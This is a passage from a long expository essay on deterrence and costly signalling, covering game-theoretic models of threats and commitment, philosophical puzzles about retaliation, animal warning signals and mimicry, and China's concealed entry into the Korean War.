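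In their simplest one-sided game, a challenger either accepts the status quo or makes a demand. If it makes a demand, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or holds firm, and holding firm means conflict. Zagare works through three versions:

- The defender would fight rather than concede, but the challenger prefers even conflict to the status quo. The challenger makes its demand and deterrence fails, because the defender's threat isn't capable.
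- Conflict is the worst outcome for both sides. The defender knows that the challenger would back down in the end, so it would resist. The challenger foresees a humiliating retreat and demands nothing. Deterrence succeeds even though neither side has a credible threat.
- Conflict is still the worst outcome for the defender, but the challenger would rather fight than back down. The defender would concede, so the challenger makes its demand.

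In this theory, deterrence requires a capable threat, but a capable threat may not be enough. A credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient. The challenger's willingness to fight on can matter more than the defender's, which puts a weaker party at a disadvantage against an opponent that could finish the war with few losses. A strong opponent that would give up if the fighting dragged on is closer to the middle case, where resistance is a viable choice for a weak defender.

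Zagare also complains that classical theorists ignore how satisfied each side already is. He quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that these theorists cannot explain why the United States did not conquer Canada sometime in the past hundred years. Canada could not have stopped the United States with any threat, but the Americans placed a high value (L) on leaving Canada alone.

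His charge of inconsistency is fair against anyone who relies on deliberate, all-out retaliation that the victim would have no reason to carry out. It applies less to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," which doesn't require anyone to be irrational.

### Whether it can be rational or right to carry out a failed threat

Philosophers took up the same problem from the side of the party making the threat. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that depends on nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. His argument runs as follows:

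1. The nation can probably prevent the attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because the enemy would be likely to discover a bluff.
2. The intention would very likely work.
3. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
4. When enormous harm and injustice are at stake, it is right to do what has the best expected results.
5. It is therefore right to form the intention to retaliate.
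6. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and if the attack came the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

So it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He thinks the principle seems obvious because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. An intention to retaliate also affects other people directly, by frightening them, and if this deters them, the retaliation never happens.

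Kavka then argues that a good and rational leader could not form this intention even though she should. If she doesn't treat the conclusive reasons against retaliating as conclusive, she isn't good, and if she does but is still disposed to retaliate, she isn't rational. She can pledge to retaliate, but she would only be trying to form the intention.

In 1983 he posed this difficulty without war or morality in his toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make you ill for a day. He is very good at detecting intentions, and he pays before you are due to drink. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink it by morning, so it's hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

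David Gauthier thought that you could, and that you should then drink. His 1984 defence of deterrence, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, has the same structure:

1. It is rational to adopt the intention that best serves your aims, and the intention to retaliate does so because it will probably prevent an attack.
2. You cannot rationally intend to do something that you know would be irrational.
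3. If the attack comes anyway, it must therefore be rational to retaliate, as long as you took this possibility into account when you formed the intention.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reports Mark Vorobej's objection to Gauthier. Being disposed to retaliate serves your aims only before the attack, so by Gauthier's own standard you should drop the disposition afterwards, and if you can foresee this, you can't rationally adopt it in the first place. Gauthier answers that you already weighed the risk that deterrence would fail and shouldn't weigh it again. MacIntosh replies that the situation has changed, because your intention to retaliate can no longer prevent the attack. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only if the party has committed itself so firmly that retaliation is assured.

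MacIntosh's own solution is for a rational party to change what it wants. If wanting to retaliate would prevent an attack, the party has good reason to start wanting to. Once it does, intending to retaliate and actually retaliating are both rational by ordinary standards. This is close to Frank's account of Jones, except that Jones already has his temper and doesn't have to acquire it by reasoning.

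In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) agrees with Gauthier that forming the intention to retaliate can be rational, but denies that this makes retaliation rational. Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He finds it sad that forming the intention, though right, may cause wrongful retaliation if deterrence fails.

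Gauthier later gave up much of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he still holds that you should drink the toxin, because with a million dollars and a day's illness you are better off than if you had never formed the intention to drink it. But carrying out a failed threat normally leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. His example is a farmer who threatens to let a shared lane decay unless his neighbour helps maintain it. If the neighbour refuses and the farmer carries out the threat, he has no usable lane, when he could have had one by making no threat and doing the work alone. By this test, a rational person can sincerely promise to return a favour but normally can't sincerely threaten to retaliate. Gauthier accepts that, if the test is correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken.

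Lewis and the later Gauthier seem right that once an attack has come, the hope of preventing it is no longer a reason to retaliate. But Lewis also doubts that anyone would face this choice knowing that retaliation was useless. After a nuclear attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles to launch, or whether a counterattack might destroy them before launch. Retaliation might be useless, or it might save whatever remained. Lewis thinks a president who intended to strike back only if it seemed right at the time would still frighten any enemy, without having to form an irrational intention.

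That helps a weaker party a lot, since in the example an attacker is deterred if it puts r at just 9%. It helps less against an attacker that can control what its victim knows. A much stronger party might be able to show the victim exactly what it has lost, stop there, and offer tolerable terms for the rest. The victim would then have a clear choice between losing 100 and losing 300.

### When the stronger party commits too

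The stronger party can use the same methods to commit itself to attacking no matter what the weaker party has threatened to do. The table shows the outcomes in the earlier example, again with the stronger party's result first.

| | Stronger party stays flexible | Stronger party commits to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker party stays flexible** | 90, −100 | 90, −100 |
| **Weaker party commits to retaliate** | 0, 0 | −910, −300 |

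If the weaker party commits first and the stronger one sees it, the stronger one does not attack. If the stronger party commits first and the weaker one sees it, the weaker one gains nothing by committing, so it submits. The stronger party's commitment either changes nothing or produces the worst outcome for both unless it comes first and the weaker party knows about it.

Each side therefore has a reason to hurry. A weaker party that doesn't know whether the stronger one has already committed will expect to gain by committing if it thinks the chance is less than one in three, because it risks losing 300 to avoid losing 100. Even a careful party could accept those odds and then find that the stronger party had already committed.

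Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, described this danger in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that agents who care about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and may do so before thinking enough about what the other side will do. Thinking longer can even seem like a disadvantage, because an agent that learns of its rival's commitment has a reason to give way to it. The two sides could then make incompatible commitments that either would have avoided with a little more patience.

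A weaker party can reduce the danger by committing to less. It might commit to retaliate only for seizures above a certain size, or leave itself a way out if it learns that the other side has already committed. But the stronger party can try to exploit any exception it knows about. If the weaker party will back down whenever the stronger one has committed first, the stronger party will try to commit first.

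### Agents that can read each other's code

Much of this trouble arises because neither side can see what the other will do. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, considers a game in which each player writes a program to act on its behalf, and each program reads the other's text before choosing.

Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and otherwise defects, the programs match and both cooperate. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and so gains nothing by switching. Players who would have defected in an ordinary single round can therefore cooperate. Tennenholtz showed more generally that such programs can support any achievable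 outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee for itself.

A threat written into a program of this kind is believable to the extent that the stronger party can read and understand the program. If the weaker party's program retaliates when attacked, the stronger party can see that r is 1, so its best choice is to submit a program that doesn't attack. Backward induction doesn't undermine the threat, because the weaker party's program never reconsiders after an attack.

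Reading each other's code doesn't settle which side gets its way, though. The weaker party can always limit its loss to 100 by submitting, and the stronger party can always get 0 by not attacking. Peace and an unpunished seizure both give each side at least that much. It is therefore also an equilibrium for the stronger party's program to attack regardless and the weaker party's program to submit. If each side writes its program hoping the other will adapt, they can still end up with −910 and −300.

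The arrangement also requires each side to know that the code it has read is the code that will run. Being readable helps a weaker party only if its program would retaliate, since otherwise the attacker would see that it won't.

### When a group has to decide

A weaker party is often an alliance or a whole population, and then r depends on how its members make decisions together. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition that owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to use them. An attacker gains B if the coalition doesn't retaliate and suffers a net loss of C if it does. If R is the probability of retaliation, an attack is worth (1 − R)B − RC. This is positive, and the attacker goes ahead, when

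**R < B / (B + C)**

In the earlier example, B is 90 and C is 910, which gives the same 9% threshold. The voting rule determines whether R reaches it. Suppose four members have one vote each, and each member has a 50% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10% chance of mistakenly doing so when there has been none.

| Votes needed | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating by mistake |
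|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 94% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 69% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 6% | 0.01% |

If a coalition requires unanimity, the chance that it retaliates falls below 9%, which is too low to deter the attack, even though each member is as likely as not to support retaliation. Requiring three votes is enough to deter, with a much smaller risk of accident than requiring one or two. Aambø's own simulations of four-member coalitions gave similar results. Equal votes performed best across the situations he tried, giving one country sole control performed worst, and a simple majority was usually the best threshold.

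Aambø assumes that members judge the evidence independently and vote honestly, which he admits is unlikely in a real coalition. Allies share intelligence, so they may all make the same mistake. Under a unanimity rule, an attacker could also block retaliation by frightening or bribing a single member. The model also takes each member's chance of voting to retaliate as given. If every member reasons backwards from its own losses and decides to submit, R is zero under any voting rule.

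## Signals that show a real cost, and imitations of them

A weaker party that would retaliate still has to convince the attacker. It can announce that if the attacker seizes something worth 100, it will do 1,000 of harm in return. But a party that has no weapons, or would back down, has every reason to make the same threat, because the threat is easy to make and the party keeps its 100 if the attacker believes it. Since dangerous and harmless parties both make the threat, the attacker learns nothing from hearing it.

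An action can be more informative than words if a harmless party wouldn't copy it. Suppose the attacker leaves alone everyone who makes some costly display and attacks everyone who doesn't. A harmless party will make the display if it costs less than being left alone is worth. To be an honest signal, the display must therefore satisfy this condition:

**cost to a dangerous party < value of being left alone < cost to a harmless party**

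If being left alone is worth 100, a display that takes 40 from a dangerous party and 120 from a harmless one meets the condition. Making the display and being left alone would put a dangerous party 60 ahead and a harmless one 20 behind, so only a dangerous party makes it, and the attacker can safely conclude that anyone who does is dangerous.

The display can also work if it costs both parties the same but they value the safety of their possessions differently. A display that costs 120 is worth making for a dangerous party that values its possessions at 150, but not for a harmless one that values them at 100. A party that values its possessions more is also more likely to fight for them, so making the display is evidence that it would fight.

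Slantchev works through a similar case in which a challenger demands something worth 10. Escalating the dispute costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger would lose 1 even if the other side gave in at once, so only tough ones escalate. The other side therefore believes them and gives in, which avoids a war.

If escalating costs the weak challenger only 7, it gains 3 when a bluff works, so it sometimes bluffs. But the cost still lowers the chance of war from 25% to 7.5% when half of all challengers are tough. Weak challengers bluff a quarter of the time whether escalating costs them 7 or nothing. The other side resists half the time if escalation is free but only 15% of the time if it costs 7, because a costly bluff is worth trying only if resistance is rare.

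A costly signal also exposes anyone who doesn't send it. In the running example, an attacker gains 90 from a harmless victim and loses 910 to a dangerous one. If 15% of weaker parties are dangerous and the attacker can't tell which, attacking one at random loses 60 on average, so the attacker leaves them all alone. If the dangerous ones then start to signal, the attacker knows that the rest are harmless and attacks them. The dangerous parties have paid for the signal and are no safer than before. Such a signal is worth its cost only if the attacker would otherwise attack.

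### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. He can sink costs by spending money at the start, for instance on mobilising troops, and that money is gone whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands, as in the previous section, so that he suffers a penalty only if he backs down. The usual example is a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

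Tying its own hands is less of a burden for a party that means what it says. Slantchev compares costly signals to a ten-year car warranty, which costs the maker of a good car little because the car will rarely need repairs, while the maker of a bad car would pay for repairs for years.

But tying its hands can also make a harmless party dangerous. In the earlier example, the weaker party loses 100 if it submits and 300 if it retaliates, but a large enough penalty for submitting would make it retaliate. Suppose nothing can deter one attacker in five. A party that ties its hands loses 300 to that attacker and nothing to the other four, an average of 60. If it stays free to submit and all five know that it would, it loses 100 every time. It does better to tie its hands, even though this creates a one-in-five chance of a ruinous war that it could have avoided by submitting.

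A sunk cost of 120 would not have tempted this party, and it would have submitted without a war. This matches one of Fearon's main results, that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He finds this puzzling, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model evidently fails in some real crises.

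One possible answer is that the penalties are often too small. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds much that is consistent with audience costs, but less evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader. The other side must also understand the penalty. Slantchev points out that an autocrat may not believe that an election could force a democratic leader to fight. A public threat may also put the opponent's honour at stake, so that neither side can retreat without humiliation.

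### What military preparations add

In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2004) argues that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties the government's hands. It sinks costs because the government pays for it whether or not there is a war. It ties the government's hands because a prepared army is more likely to win, which gives the government less reason to back down. He finds it hard to think of a military measure that only sinks costs, and suggests that exercises far from the likely battlefield might be one.

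In an example from his lecture notes, a weak challenger facing a tough opponent would lose 10 by giving in and 15 by fighting. Mobilising adds 7 to its losses in either case but makes war 10 better for it, so it would now lose 17 by giving in and only 12 by fighting. The opponent would have lost 1 by fighting this challenger, but now expects to lose 11, compared with 10 if it gives in. Mobilising has therefore made the challenger willing to fight and the opponent unwilling, whereas a public promise could have changed only the challenger's choice.

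This also changes which crises end in war. In the 2004 model, a challenger that cares little about the territory doesn't mobilise, and one that cares a great deal mobilises so heavily that the defender gives up. War comes from challengers in between, which mobilise enough to be willing to fight but not enough to make the defender concede. By then, the two sides fight because their own preparations have made fighting the better choice for both, not because either has misjudged the other.

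A very weak party gets less from ordinary preparations, since another regiment hardly changes its prospects against an attacker with a 95% chance of winning. It can still both show resolve and make an attack more dangerous by spending to protect its means of retaliation. Digging shelters for missiles is expensive and raises q, the chance that the missiles survive an attack. The attacker then has more to fear even if it learns nothing about the defender's resolve from the expense.

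### Gazelles and the handicap principle

Biologists arrived at the idea of costly signals independently. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals are reliable because they are a burden, an idea known as the handicap principle. A loud call or an exhausting display uses energy that an animal in poor condition can't spare. Predators and prey are a useful test of the principle because they are so unequal and because biologists can count the prey that get eaten.

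Thomson's gazelles often respond to a predator by stotting, or leaping high with all four legs held stiff, which seems a poor way to escape. In a 1988 study, FitzGibbon and Fanshawe found that gazelles were far more likely to stot at wild dogs, which run their prey down over long distances, than at cheetahs, which creep up on it. The dogs tended to pick out gazelles that stotted at lower rates. Among the gazelles they chased, those that escaped were more likely to have stotted, and stotted for longer, than those that died. Gazelles also stotted less in the dry season, when they were probably in worse condition.

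FitzGibbon and Fanshawe suggested that a gazelle's stotting is an honest signal that it can outrun a predator. If so, the gazelle and the dogs hunting it both gain, because they avoid a long chase that would probably fail. This is deterrence by denial, because the gazelle shows that an attack would have a low probability of success (p) and doesn't threaten harm.

The dogs' choice of target is better evidence for this than the survival of the gazelles that stotted. A fit gazelle would both stot more and run faster, so it would escape more often even if dogs ignored stotting. Even so, the dogs may have chosen their targets by some other sign of weakness that goes with feeble stotting. The blog post *antelope pronking* (2013), on Why Evolution Is True, warns that the data are scanty and the results barely significant, and it finds no explanation of stotting highly convincing. Another biologist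 who studied stotting, Tim Caro, thought that it shows a predator that the gazelle has seen it.

Gazelles deal differently with predators that rely on surprise. FitzGibbon (1994), in *The costs and benefits of predator inspection behaviour in Thomson's gazelles*, reports that they often walk towards a cheetah or lion and follow it, for 14 minutes on average and sometimes for more than an hour. They rarely approach predators that hunt by running. Following a cheetah shows that the gazelle has noticed it, so the cheetah has lost the advantage of surprise. A slow gazelle can show this as well as a fast one. The signal doesn't have to be wasteful to be reliable, because a gazelle can't follow a cheetah it hasn't noticed.

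This points to a limit of the handicap principle. For a signal to be honest, faking it must do a cheat more harm than good, but an honest signaller may lose very little by giving it, like the maker of the good car. Waste is one way to meet this condition, and often a poor one. Some animal signals are easy for cheats to copy, but stay mostly reliable because other animals occasionally test them. A little cheating persists because animals would lose more by testing every signal than they would gain.

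### How predators learn warning colours

Many poisonous insects and frogs are brightly coloured, a combination that biologists call aposematism. A predator can't see poison, so the colour serves as a warning, and most predators have to learn the connection by eating something unpleasant.

Thompson and Portugal (2025), in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic*, tested this with 2,400 pastry caterpillars pinned to trees on a university campus in England. Half were plain green and half were black with yellow stripes. All were edible for the first 11 sessions. For the next 11, the striped ones contained quinine, which is bitter but harmless.

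While every caterpillar was edible, birds took both kinds at an increasing rate, and the protection from stripes fell just short of statistical significance. After the quinine was added, the share of green caterpillars taken kept rising but the share of striped ones did not, and birds took significantly fewer striped ones. Over the whole experiment, they took 1,030 green caterpillars and 730 striped ones. The quinine always came later in the year, so the season may have affected the birds' behaviour, but a change of season alone would not obviously have protected only one colour.

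Birds can also learn without tasting anything. Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues (2021), in *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey signals*, put coloured almond flakes in pairs of feeders in a Cambridgeshire wood. One colour in each pair was unpalatable. They recorded the visits of 191 electronically tagged wild blue tits and great tits, three quarters of them juveniles, and repeated the test with three pairs of colours. Each time, the share of visits to the unpalatable feeder fell below 10% within eight days.

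The researchers also estimated how often each bird had seen others eat the unpalatable flakes, based on which birds usually fed together. Birds that had probably seen more of these meals were less likely to choose that colour. Seeing others eat good flakes had a weaker and less consistent effect. This may be because a bird that bites something nasty reacts visibly, shaking its head and wiping its beak. One bad meal can therefore warn several predators, so fewer prey die before predators learn to avoid them.

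A hungry predator takes more risks. For *Global selection on insect antipredator coloration* (2025), Medina, Exnerová and colleagues put out 15,018 paper moths at 21 sites on six continents. The moths came in three designs, which Science News describes in *Is camouflage better than warning colors* as a barklike camouflage, a typical orange-and-black warning pattern, and an unusual turquoise-and-black one. Each moth carried a mealworm, and the researchers counted how many the birds ate over eight days. Warning patterns did better where there was less predation overall. *Predator competition and environmental context shape antipredator colour strategies*, a summary by the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, reports that competition among predators increased early attacks and slowed learning. Unusual warning patterns did worse where typical ones were common.

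The mealworms were edible, so every moth with warning colours was signalling a defence it didn't have. The typical pattern could still protect a moth because it resembled real poisonous insects nearby, but none of those insects looked like the turquoise one. Warning colours gave the least protection where birds most needed food.

### When the first bearers die

A bird may kill a caterpillar while learning to avoid its colours, so it is hard to see at first how natural selection could favour a signal that helps only the caterpillars the bird meets later.

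Leimar, Enquist and Sillén-Tullberg offered an answer in 1986, in the first game-theoretical model of the problem. As Scaramangas and Broom (2022), in *Aposematic signalling in prey-predator systems*, explain it, an inexperienced predator starts with some chance e of attacking a prey animal that it meets. Each encounter reduces that chance by a fraction h, so that after n encounters it is

**e(1 − h)ⁿ**

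The fraction is larger if the prey is more unpleasant or easier to recognise. If e is 1 and h is 0.5, the chance of attack falls from 100% to 50%, then 25%, and so on. However many of these prey the predator meets in its life, it attacks about two on average. If the prey is duller and h is only 0.2, it attacks about five. Bright prey are easier to find, but that hardly matters once there is a limit on how many each predator will attack. In a group of 100, the average risk from each new predator is 2% for a bright member and 5% for a dull one.

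Predators would eat a group of only two warning-coloured prey. Thompson and Portugal cite an earlier experiment in which birds attacked a larger percentage of warning-coloured prey when these were rare. A new colour can still survive while it is rare if predators are wary of unfamiliar food, or if the prey live among relatives who benefit when predators learn to avoid that colour.

Poison can also save the individual that carries it. Birds often taste an unpleasant insect and drop it alive, so each insect benefits from carrying its own poison instead of relying on its neighbours'. If a predator attacks one bearer in ten, and poison saves half of those attacked, then it saves about 5% of the animals that carry it. It is worth having if making it reduces an animal's offspring by less than about 5%. In the 1986 model, the best level of defence rises when attacked prey are more likely to survive,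 and when stronger defences make predators learn faster.

A brighter animal is not necessarily more poisonous. Scaramangas and Broom find that, depending on the conditions, evolution can produce stable populations in which brighter animals are more poisonous or ones in which they are less poisonous. They also correct a common claim that the 1986 model predicts the second pattern. That model compared only camouflaged prey with signalling prey and did not consider signal strength. The size of a display can therefore be a poor guide to the harm an attacker would suffer, even when the display is broadly honest.

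### Mimicry and bluff

A harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes gets some of the wasp's protection. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, and it works only if there are enough wasps.

Suppose a harmless victim is worth 1 to a predator and a dangerous one costs it 4. If a share d of the animals with stripes are dangerous, attacking one at random is worth

**(1 − d) × 1 − d × 4 = 1 − 5d**

This is negative only if d is more than one fifth, so the predator stays away while there are fewer than four mimics for every dangerous animal. If mimics multiply beyond that, the predator gains on average by attacking striped animals. It then eats mimics and also attacks some of the dangerous animals, which suffer because they were copied.

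The more harm a dangerous party can do to an attacker, the more bluffers it can protect. In the running example, the 9% threshold from the previous section now applies to the share of victims that are dangerous, so one dangerous party can protect about ten harmless ones that look the same. An attacker facing a single state can treat this share as the probability that a state behaving this way would really inflict the harm.

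Bluffing is therefore most likely to work for people and states when few others in their position are bluffing and the threatened harm is severe compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Bluffers depend on others who do carry out their threats, but they make those threats less believable. Those who aren't bluffing so have a reason to choose signals that are harder to fake, unless those signals would reveal something the attacker could use against them.

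These figures assume that the attacker must either attack fully or stay away. A predator that can take a small bite first is much harder to fool. If a cautious taste lowers its payoff by 0.1 and reveals whether the prey is dangerous, the expected payoff from tasting is (1 − d) − 0.1. The predator will taste every striped animal unless more than 90% are dangerous, so the largest possible share of mimics falls from 80% to 10%. The dangerous animals can tolerate this if they usually survive a taste.

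States test each other in a similar way, by making small incursions or arresting a few people to see what happens. A much stronger party can often do this at little risk, because it has less to fear from a limited response. Some threats can't be tested in part, such as a single device that would either destroy everything or do nothing. If the threat might be a bluff, the attacker still has to decide whether to attack without knowing. But it is also hardest to believe that anyone would carry out a threat that large in response to a small test.

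### Committing in advance to a rule for signalling

A defender that must sacrifice a great deal to signal honestly may be able to reduce that sacrifice. In September 2026, Sawada and colleagues proposed that a state decide how it will signal before it knows how strongly it will feel about a dispute. It would still be free to fight or back down.

In this model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. The defender has either high resolve, meaning that it values the object enough to fight for it, or low resolve, meaning that it would give the object up. Only the defender knows which. It can spend money publicly before the challenger decides whether to attack. The defender, in turn, doesn't know how much the challenger wants the object.

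In one of their numerical examples, the object is worth 3 to a defender with high resolve and 0.8 to one with low resolve. In a war, the defender would have a 60% chance of winning and would suffer losses of 1.5 either way. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 to the defender with high resolve, which is better than giving up, and −1.02 to the one with low resolve. When a challenger is sure the defender will fight, it attacks only if it values the object at more than 1, and 40% of challengers value it at less than that.

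If a defender with low resolve passed for a resolute one, it would therefore keep its 0.8 in 40% of cases, which is worth 0.32 on average. By the condition for an honest signal, the resolute defender has to spend at least 0.32 to be believed.

Now suppose that the defender has bound itself in advance to a rule that the challenger knows. If the defender turns out to have high resolve, it will spend 0.1, the smallest amount available. If it has low resolve, it will spend nothing. The challenger can tell the two apart as well as before, because the rule prevents a defender with low resolve from copying the signal. The spending no longer has to be large enough to deter imitators, so any visible amount will do.

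If high resolve is more likely than not, the defender can save even more by reversing the rule, so that it spends 0.1 if its resolve is low and nothing if its resolve is high. Spending nothing then signals high resolve, and the defender spends only in the less likely case. The table shows its average spending in this example.

| Chance of high resolve | Without a binding rule | Rule: spend 0.1 if resolve is high | Rule: spend 0.1 if resolve is low |
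|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.064 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.256 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The probability of war is the same in every column. War happens only when a resolute defender meets a challenger that nothing could deter.

Neither rule works if the defender can abandon it after learning its resolve. Under the ordinary rule, a defender with low resolve could spend 0.1, pass for a resolute one and gain 0.32. Under the reversed rule, it is supposed to spend 0.1 to signal that it will back down, but it could spend nothing and look strong. It would cheat in both cases. The challenger would expect this and stop believing the signal, so the resolute defender would have to go back to spending 0.32.

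Tying hands can still do better if the penalties are large enough. In the same example, a penalty of about 0.53 for backing down is enough to deter imitators, and no defender ever incurs it, because a defender that accepts the penalty always fights. But if a state can create only small penalties, defenders with low resolve bluff. Challengers then test some defenders that turn out to be resolute, which leads to more wars. When penalties are too small to stop bluffing, Sawada and colleagues find that a binding rule for spending always leaves the defender better off on average and makes war less likely.

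They suggest that laws or automated systems could provide the commitment, and cite the American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to prepared military measures, as a partial example. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara noted that the Soviets would read any reduction in readiness as a sign, but also complained that the bombers' alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

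Measuring resolve is likely to be the difficult part. A law can require a government to spend money when the national interest in a dispute is high, but an official or an algorithm has to assess how high it is. A government that finds it has low resolve would want the assessment to show the opposite. Unless the challenger can trust the assessment, the government can still cheat by manipulating it instead of the spending. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to later research.

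Their method also assumes that a resolute defender would choose to fight, which a very weak one might not. If the defender's chance of winning were 5% instead of 60%, with the same costs, it would fight only for something it valued at more than 30. Otherwise it would back down however resolute it was, and spending money on signals would be useless. Even a defender certain to fight would deter only the 17% of challengers that valued the object below about 0.42. If it could raise the challenger's cost of war from 0.4 to 2, it would deter 84% of them, even with the same 5% chance of winning.

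## Costs the attacker does not see

The signals described so far require the defender to spend money or effort, or to give up the freedom to back down. Showing a weapon can also make it less useful, because the attacker learns what it will face and can then destroy the weapon, avoid it or counter it. Hiding the weapon prevents this, but a weapon can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

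Suppose a stronger party is about to seize something worth 100 to a weaker one. The weaker party has a force that the attacker doesn't know about. If it keeps the force hidden, the attacker will go ahead, but a surprise counterattack will win back 60. If it shows the force, the attacker may call off the attack. But if the attacker still goes ahead, it will come prepared, and the force will win back only 10.

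The weaker party therefore loses 40 for certain if it hides the force. If it shows the force, it loses nothing if the attacker holds back and 90 if the attacker attacks anyway. It should show the force only if doing so raises the chance of deterring the attack above about 56%.

This dilemma is most severe for deterrence by denial, because troops and minefields work much better against an enemy who isn't expecting them. A missile that can only strike the attacker's cities gains little from surprise, so its owner only needs to hide its location.

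### China's entry into the Korean War

By the end of September 1950, American-led United Nations forces had routed the North Korean army and were approaching the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. The United States had to decide whether to cross it and unify the country by force. The main uncertainty was whether China would intervene.

According to Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2009), the Americans saw no large Chinese force crossing the Yalu River into Korea, no air-raid preparations in Beijing and no mobilisation of China's economy. China had also not intervened just after the American landing at Inchon, when doing so would have made the most military sense. It had issued warnings in its state media and sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel that it knew the Americans distrusted. At one point it said that South Korean troops could cross the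 38th parallel as long as American ones did not.

A country that was bluffing could have done all of this just as easily, so the Americans concluded that the risk was negligible. In late November, their Far East Command still estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, launched an offensive on 24 November that he expected to bring the troops home by Christmas.

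China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched over mountain roads and hid themselves, their animals and their equipment during the day. If they had to march in daylight, every man stood still when an aircraft passed, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. Their counterattack defeated MacArthur's offensive.

Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain. If China wanted to protect its border, he argued, it could have entered early and conspicuously, perhaps around Pyongyang. The UN forces might then have been content with what they had already won and unwilling to fight a second war for the rest of North Korea. Hiding its army allowed China to stun the UN forces with a surprise attack, but it gave up any chance of deterring them.

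Slantchev answers that a visible army might not have survived long enough to fight. The UN forces controlled the air, and MacArthur had assured President Truman that there would be "the greatest slaughter" if the Chinese tried to intervene. If the Americans were already determined to unify Korea, a visible deployment would also have given them reason to send more forces.

In the example's terms, the question is whether showing their army gave China's leaders a better than 56% chance of stopping the Americans. Slantchev thinks that by the time Mao decided to intervene, China may no longer have been able to deter them without open Soviet support. A deployment in early October, before the Americans had committed themselves to unification, would probably have had a better chance. But if it had failed, the Chinese army would have been exposed to bombing for longer.

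### Why a strong party may pretend to be weak

In Slantchev's model, a challenger demands a share of something worth 100, and its opponent accepts or goes to war. The challenger knows whether it is strong or weak, but the opponent doesn't. An opponent that chooses war can first spend resources preparing for it, which is worthwhile only against a strong challenger.

In an example using his formulas, a strong challenger has a 90% chance of beating an unprepared opponent and a 70% chance of beating a prepared one. A weak challenger's chances are 30% and 25%. War costs each side 5, and preparing costs the opponent another 8. The opponent therefore prepares only if it thinks the challenger is more than 20% likely to be strong.

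Suppose half of all challengers are strong. In one equilibrium, weak challengers always demand 47, while strong ones sometimes demand 83 and sometimes pretend to be weak by demanding 47. The table shows what a strong challenger can expect from each demand.

| Demand | Chance of war | Result if accepted | Result of war | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 94% | 83 | 65, against a prepared opponent | 66 |
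| 47 | 50% | 47 | 85, against an unprepared opponent | 66 |

A strong challenger that makes the smaller demand gets less from a settlement but does better in a war, because the opponent has not prepared. Both demands give it the same average payoff, so it is willing to make either. In this equilibrium, a quarter of the time, it pretends to be weak by making the smaller demand. If it did so more often, the opponent would start preparing after small demands too.

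Strong challengers pretend more often when preparing is expensive. If the cost of preparing rises from 8 to 10, they do it half the time. They also pretend more often when the opponent starts out thinking that strength is unlikely. With 30% of challengers strong instead of 50%, the figure rises from 25% to 58%. (Slantchev's wording suggests the reverse, but this is what his formula gives.)

In the model, a strong challenger pretends less often when surprise brings a bigger advantage, because its opponent has more to lose by being caught unprepared and so prepares on weaker suspicion. If the challenger's chance of winning against an unprepared opponent rises from 90% to 95%, it pretends only 18% of the time.

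An attacker therefore can't assume that a quiet opponent is harmless. This helps opponents that are weak. If strong challengers always revealed themselves, a weak one could safely demand only 35, because the other side would know it was weak. Slantchev suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage because public debate makes it harder for their leaders to hide how willing they are to fight. An unwilling leader then gets worse terms, and a willing one runs a higher risk of war.

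A side that pretends to be weak can also mislead itself. If its opponent then acts boldly, it will attribute this to its own deception and may overlook the opponent's real strength. Even without deception, as Baliga and Sjöström explain in their survey, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when each side knows its own strength better than the other does.

### Leaving the attacker in doubt

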